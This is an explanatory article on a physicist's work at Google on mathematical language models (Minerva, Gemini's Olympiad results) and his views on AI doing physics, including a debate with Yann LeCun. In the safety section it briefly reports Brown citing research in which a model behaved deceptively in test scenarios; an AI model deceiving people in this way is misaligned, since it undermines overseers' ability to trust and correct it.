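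The automatic scoring checked only the final answer, so solutions with bad reasoning could also be marked correct. The group read the middle-sized model's solutions to 100 MATH problems and estimated that 8% of its correct answers came from faulty or incomplete arguments. The estimate rose to 30% at the hardest level, where the scores are therefore least trustworthy.

Another worry was that Minerva had memorized the test. The researchers took 100 problems that it answered with high confidence, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training data and found none. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems it had solved, and its accuracy did not clearly fall. Twenty is a small sample, but in a third check, discarding solutions that closely resembled the official ones barely changed the score.

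Brown is not among the paper's 14 authors, and they don't thank him. Dyer is an author, as are Gur-Ari and Neyshabur, who were two of the four co-leads. Several Google teams worked on the paper, so its authors were not necessarily in Blueshift. Minerva is part of the history of the team Brown now leads, but there is no basis for crediting him with it.

### The relativity exam

Brown told Patel in December 2024 that he had tracked language models' progress over the same years by giving them the final exam from his Stanford graduate course on general relativity. Three years earlier they had scored zero. A year earlier they had performed like a weak student who still belonged in the class. In the previous couple of months they had begun to get nearly everything right, and he was retiring the test.

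Brown explained that a student taking a physics exam has to use knowledge of physics to turn a description in words into a mathematical problem, and then solve it. Many mathematics tests do not require the first step, which he thought perhaps only language models, among computer systems, could manage.

Brown never published the questions, so they were probably not in the models' training data, but nobody else can repeat the test. He didn't give Patel exact marks, the number of questions or the names of the models, and he works for a company that builds such models. He said that the exam may be easy by the standards of graduate courses. Its subject fills many textbooks, and doing well on it falls well short of doing research. Brown added that one could certainly write research problems that the models of the time would fail.

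His account of how evaluation had changed is useful because it does not depend on his own marking. A few years earlier, he said, models failed standard high school problems that researchers copied from the internet. By late 2024, researchers had to hire people with doctorates, who might each come up with one great problem a day. Patel gave a similar example from outside Google. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had reported that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, earned a B or an A− in his introductory quantum computing class.

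### Gemini and the Mathematical Olympiad

The Aspen biography describes Brown as a core contributor to Gemini but doesn't specify which versions he worked on or what he did. The link between Blueshift and Gemini is clearer for some of his colleagues. Neyshabur held the title of Gemini team lead while co-leading Blueshift, and Dyer is sixteenth on the very long author list of the Gemini 1.5 technical report by Reid, Savinov and colleagues.

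In 2024 a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialized for mathematics passed 90% on MATH, two years after Minerva had reached 50%. A former member of Blueshift says they helped the team build the first model to pass 90%, and that they also had a part in the first AI system to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. This is one participant's account, and it doesn't describe Brown's role in either project.

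Google DeepMind (2024) announced the silver-medal result in July 2024. Two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's six problems. The acknowledgments in AI Singapore's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) list Neyshabur, Dyer and a third Minerva author, Henryk Michalewski, among the many people thanked for their help.

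Minerva wrote ordinary mathematical prose, which a computer could not check. AlphaProof instead worked in a formal language, in which software can verify each step of a proof. For the 2024 Olympiad, experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the systems then needed two to three days of computation. A year later Google DeepMind went back to ordinary language. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Gemini read the official problems, wrote its proofs in prose and finished within the students' time limit of four and a half hours. It solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

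The model used Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. Like Minerva's voting, this spends more computation on each problem, but voting works by counting matching answers, and an Olympiad proof has no single final answer. The researchers had also used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model further on proofs and other multi-step problems. They gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions. Thang Luong, who led the technical work, nevertheless told Axios that the model was "actually very close to the main Gemini model" that Google already offered (*Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025).

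This test was stricter than MATH in that Olympiad coordinators graded each full proof by the standard they apply to students, so a correct answer with bad reasoning would have lost points. The coordinators confirmed that the solutions were complete and correct, but did not examine the model or how Google had run it.

Luong and Lockhart do not list Brown among the several dozen leads and key contributors in the credits. They name him near the end, among 57 people they thank for "support, collaboration, and advice", a group that also includes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Vinay Ramasesh, another of Minerva's authors, is listed as a key contributor. The announcement credits the Deep Think team with the underlying research and does not mention Blueshift, so it doesn't support calling the gold medal a Blueshift result.

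Models have since moved from competition problems to open research questions. In 2026, Brown and Patel discussed an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Brown suggested that mathematicians may have missed the disproof because they believed the conjecture was true.

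## What Brown has said about AI, 2024 to 2026

### The last thing left to learn

Brown's relativity exam tested whether language models could use general relativity. In the same December 2024 interview, Patel asked him how far they were from being able to invent it. Brown said he had heard, and more or less agreed, that getting from the physics known around 1900 to Einstein's theory might be the very last thing they learn to do. He called general relativity the greatest leap humanity ever made, and thought that once a model could make the same leap there wouldn't be much left for humans to do. He said the timing was "not totally clear", but suggested "perhaps in 10 years".

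Skeptics often call language models interpolators, meaning they fill gaps between examples they have already seen. Brown accepted the word "in some sense" but denied that it implies a limit on what models can do. He said that models keep interpolating at higher levels of abstraction, and that at a high enough level the step from Newton's gravity to Einstein's is also interpolation. He added that we may learn something about human intelligence from this as well.

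Brown's argument answers the claim that interpolators can never discover anything, but it doesn't establish when AI models will make discoveries. If every discovery counts as interpolation at a high enough level of abstraction, calling models interpolators no longer helps predict what they will fail at, and one has to look at what they do. By Brown's account, in late 2024 they mostly did undergraduate-level work, and he had not seen even "a toy version" of inventing general relativity.

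Physicists at the time used models as assistants. Brown said that asking one to "quantize gravity for me" did not work, but that models were very good at finding relevant papers and at private tutoring. He had recently tried to explain to someone why LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, uses squeezed light, and realized that he didn't understand it himself. A model identified exactly where his reasoning went wrong. He guessed that there were at least a thousand papers on the subject, and said that models were usually weaker on topics with only a handful.

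Patel asked why systems that had read nearly everything hadn't already made simple discoveries by connecting facts from different fields. Brown conceded that a human who had read and remembered as much would probably be stronger. He compared the models to chess programs, which examine far more positions than a human player of the same strength and so must be worse at judging each one.

### How a computer would recognize a good theory

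Patel then proposed getting around weak judgment by running a thousand copies of a model, having each spend a year on a different odd fact in physics, and keeping the best line of reasoning. Brown thought this could be productive but saw a difficulty in the last step, because the computer has to identify which line is best. Parallel search works most easily on problems whose answers are quick to check, and a new theory of space and time is not quick to check. A computer that came up with special relativity could check that the mathematics was consistent, but testing the prediction that moving clocks run slow would require an experiment in the physical world.

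Patel suggested checking candidates against the huge stores of existing astronomical data. Brown replied that the winning theory is not always the one that fits the data best. The first sun-centered model of the planets' motions fitted the observations no better than the old model. A computer programmed only to improve the fit would go on adding epicycles, the small extra circles used to correct the planets' paths. Brown said that physicists have often preferred a new theory because it was more beautiful, and that beauty has been a reliable guide, so "we'd have to teach these LLMs beauty".

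Patel pointed out that human physicists have the same problem, and Brown said they had only "sort of solved it". Anyone who claims to have a faster sorting algorithm can test it by running it. In physics, respected professors disagree about which directions are worth exploring, and a research program can go on for a long time before data settle the matter. This makes beauty hard to teach. Reinforcement learning, which helped Gemini with Olympiad proofs, needs a way to decide which attempts succeeded, and the experts who would have to judge new theories don't agree.

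### The debate with Yann LeCun

A year later Brown defended language models against Yann LeCun, one of their best-known critics. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was Meta's chief AI scientist and had announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company. They met at an event in the *Scientific Controversies* series, which the physicist Janna Levin hosts for the arts and science center Pioneer Works. The center's event page is titled *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*, and the video, *Do LLMs Understand?* (2025), came out in December.

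Levin began with quick questions, including whether language models understand what they are saying. Brown answered yes and LeCun "sort of", according to TeamDay's summary of the debate, *Do LLMs Understand?*

According to The Decoder, Brown compared next-token prediction to natural selection. Natural selection follows a simple rule, to leave more offspring, and at sufficient scale it has produced enormous complexity. He argued that predicting the next token, also a simple rule, can produce abilities nobody designed. As evidence, he said models had solved Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. He also said that when researchers trace what happens inside a model as it does mathematics, they find circuits for the calculation that developed during training without anyone programming them. Brown saw no sign that progress was leveling off and expected more data and computing power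 to bring further gains.

LeCun agreed that the models are useful and hold more knowledge in text form than any person. His objection concerned the physical world. A language has a finite vocabulary, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next token. It can't do the same for video, which has a practically infinite number of possible next frames. LeCun said that researchers had tried for 20 years to learn how the world works by predicting video pixel by pixel, and had failed. He favors systems like his own design, JEPA, which ignore most of the detail, build an abstract description of a scene and predict how that description will change.

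He also compared a model's training with a child's. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. TeamDay's summary gives a rate of 2 megabytes per second through the optic nerve, so the child has taken in about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, close to the model's total. (The Decoder gives 20 megabytes per second, which would make the child's total about ten times larger than the model's.) The child has learned how objects fall and that they still exist when hidden, but LeCun said no robot could yet clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher.

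The child and the model have therefore taken in about the same number of bytes. This comparison supports LeCun's claim that text is the wrong kind of data better than it supports his claim that models need too much of it. His example of a teenager who can learn to drive in about 20 hours is better support for the second claim.

According to TeamDay, Brown answered that learning speed isn't the same as intelligence. A cat learns to walk in a week and a human takes a year, but the cat doesn't end up smarter. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, needed far more games than any grandmaster has played, but it became far better than all of them. LeCun took the same example as proof that computers are bad at learning chess.

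How much this matters depends on how easily a system can practice. AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed because a computer can simulate chess perfectly with very little computation. Mathematics is similar, since a model can attempt problems without acting in the physical world. A robot learning to wash dishes and a scientist who needs a new measurement are both limited by how fast physical processes happen. Brown's best evidence came from mathematics and LeCun's from household chores and driving, and neither set of examples refutes the other. LeCun has not changed his mind since. In April 2026 he told an audience that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

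### Consciousness and safety

LeCun said present models are "absolutely not" conscious, and Brown said "probably not". During the closing questions, in which the philosopher David Chalmers took part, Brown said AI systems could become conscious by about 2036 if progress continues at the present pace. He thinks consciousness comes from the way a system processes information, so it could arise in silicon as well as in carbon.

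The date depends on that premise at least as much as on the pace of progress. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body could accept every forecast Brown makes about capability and still reject this one. Brown wasn't confident that anyone would recognize a conscious machine. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, a set of notes on the debate, he said all current theories of consciousness are poor and called for "extreme humility". He hopes AI will help. Biologists use fruit flies as a model organism for studying complicated processes, and Brown called neural networks the first model organism for intelligence. Researchers can freeze a network, rewind it and examine each of its states, which they can't do with a brain.

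LeCun considered the question less important. He defined emotion as the anticipation of outcomes, so a machine that can predict whether an action will help or hinder its goal would have something that functions as emotion.

Both men expected AI to bring a renaissance rather than a disaster, though Brown said only "most likely" and was the more worried of the two. He argued that a more powerful technology deserves more concern, and that developers need to train models carefully to follow instructions. He cited Anthropic research in which a model behaved deceptively in test scenarios.

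LeCun compared AI safety to making jet engines reliable, a hard but solvable engineering problem. He said future systems should have fixed objectives and built-in guardrails, much as evolution gave people social inhibitions. He was more afraid that a few companies with closed models would come to control the information everyone receives.

These positions on safety follow largely from the earlier disagreement. LeCun said that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot really plan. Brown expects the same kind of model to keep improving, so its current limits do not reassure him.

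### Training sand to think

In January 2026 Brown gave a lecture on AI to a general audience in Aspen, Colorado, titled *Training Sand to Think* after the sand used to make silicon chips. The Aspen Center for Physics' abstract said that in a few years models had gone from "babbling preschoolers" to Olympiad gold medalists "and now beyond", and that Brown would speculate about what this meant for physics if it continued. That week he was also running a conference on how theoretical physics can help explain neural networks. The Center's *Theoretical Physics for Artificial Intelligence* lists Ethan Dyer, the Minerva author, who had moved to Anthropic, among his fellow organizers.

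Brown has had to update the abstract for this talk over time. In the version for Stanford University in April 2025, models had reached "undergraduate and beyond". By the June 2026 version for the Perimeter Institute, they had reached "graduate student and beyond".

Brown gave another lecture titled *Training Sand to Think* at Perimeter, a physics institute in Canada, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called it "amazingly good". Brown told the audience that he had written about 40 physics papers but had stopped writing them by hand, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Hinton盛赞，Gemini核心贡献者演讲* (2026). Writing them that way had come to feel like a guilty pleasure compared with his work on AI.

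He also returned to chess, according to *Training Sand to Think*, Video Highlight's summary of the lecture. Early chess computers were strong at tactics and search but weak at strategy, or "taste", and he saw the same pattern in science. Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best humans. Human players also improved by learning from the programs, and the game became more popular. He expects the near future in science to be a similar collaboration, though he grants that mathematics and physics are much more complicated than chess and that progress could stall. He said present models show little initiative and learn slowly.

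Brown argued that if someone does build an "AI Einstein", it can be copied, and there could soon be billions of them. How much physics they would produce depends on whether they can divide up the work, which was the subject of his next conversation with Patel.

### How much can thinking alone achieve?

In their second interview, in mid-2026, Patel asked how far AI could get in physics without experiments. Brown called general relativity an extreme case because Einstein needed so few facts. One was that nothing travels faster than light, together with the symmetry behind that limit, which Einstein had already worked out in special relativity. The other was the equivalence principle. The mass that makes an object hard to accelerate is exactly the mass that gravity pulls on. This is why a brick and a feather fall at the same rate in a vacuum.

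Brown said that only a limited number of ideas are worth trying from there, and that enough language models could explore "the entire tree" in parallel, each with a different assumption to keep or abandon.

Fields differ in how many options researchers have at each step and how much experimentation they need to rule options out. Suppose reaching a theory takes ten choices in a row. With three options each time, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible theories, and a large company could assign a model to each. With ten options each time, there are ten billion. If an experiment can identify the right option after each choice, researchers only need to examine 100 options, ten at each step.

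Brown placed string theory at one end of this range. Testing it directly would take a particle collider the size of a galaxy, so its researchers rely on mathematical consistency and on whether a theory agrees with known physics where it should. He said that can work if very few theories are consistent, but thinking will never find the right one if the number is unlimited. In condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, researchers often just have to do the experiment. Brown also noted that physicists have since tried to repeat Einstein's success, mostly without luck, and that Einstein himself failed later in life.

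The plan looks easier in hindsight than it would have in 1907. Newton had checked the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a thousand, and by Einstein's time experimenters had confirmed it to one part in a billion. In Newton's theory the equality was a coincidence. Brown had said earlier in the interview that Einstein's genius lay in treating it as the central clue. A model in Einstein's position would have had to pick that fact out of everything else known about physics, which means searching a much larger tree than if it had been told where to start.

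Another of Brown's stories shows how a search could go wrong. Before finishing general relativity, Einstein used the equivalence principle to predict how much the sun bends starlight, but got only half the correct value. Astronomers tried to measure the effect during eclipses, but clouds ruined one expedition and the outbreak of the First World War stopped another. Einstein corrected the prediction during the war, and Arthur Eddington's expedition confirmed the new value in 1919. Brown thought Einstein was lucky that the early attempts failed. A computer that dropped every idea at its first wrong prediction would have dropped this one. As with the problem of judgment from 2024, the search needs a way to judge which ideas to keep after a wrong prediction.

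### Will people understand the results?

Patel also asked whether humans could keep up with the physics that AI discovers. Brown thought they wouldn't keep up entirely, but would do much better than pessimists expect. Many mathematicians fear that models will produce enormous proofs in Lean that a computer can check but no person can learn anything from. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "indigestion". Brown expects models to become superhuman at explaining as well as at proving, and to keep reworking a difficult proof until people can follow it.

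Brown cited a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI had solved a few months earlier. The proof was in ordinary mathematical language, and human mathematicians then used its ideas to prove new theorems. He said the disproof of the unit distance conjecture was also "totally comprehensible". When Patel replied, "To you, perhaps," Brown narrowed the claim to some mathematicians and added that he isn't one.

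### The evidence so far

The unit distance result is good evidence for part of this. According to a May 2026 report in The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians verified the OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture, so at least some experts could follow it. The result also fits Brown's point that models will patiently pursue an approach that people consider a waste of time. But he set a higher standard for superhuman explainers, which would make hard proofs easy rather than just possible for experts to follow.

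In his *Training Sand to Think* lecture at Perimeter, Brown gave more evidence of progress on problems with definite answers, according to Video Highlight. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts with doctorates score about 70%. Models went from random guessing to nearly perfect scores by early 2025. Critics suspected that models had memorized answers from the internet, so researchers wrote new problems that closely resembled those in existing tests. The models' scores barely changed.

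All of these problems came with a clear question, and experts could check the answers. Inventing general relativity is different because nobody states the question in advance. Progress on problems with a clear question may still help. Brown told Patel in 2024 that making a model better at one thing generally makes it better at others.

He said then that it is difficult to judge a new theory. Neither a test with an answer key nor a proof that experts can verify measures the ability to do so. In his comparison with chess, he likewise described computers as strong at search and weak at taste. A thousand copies of a model with that weakness would produce more theories but would be no better at choosing among them.
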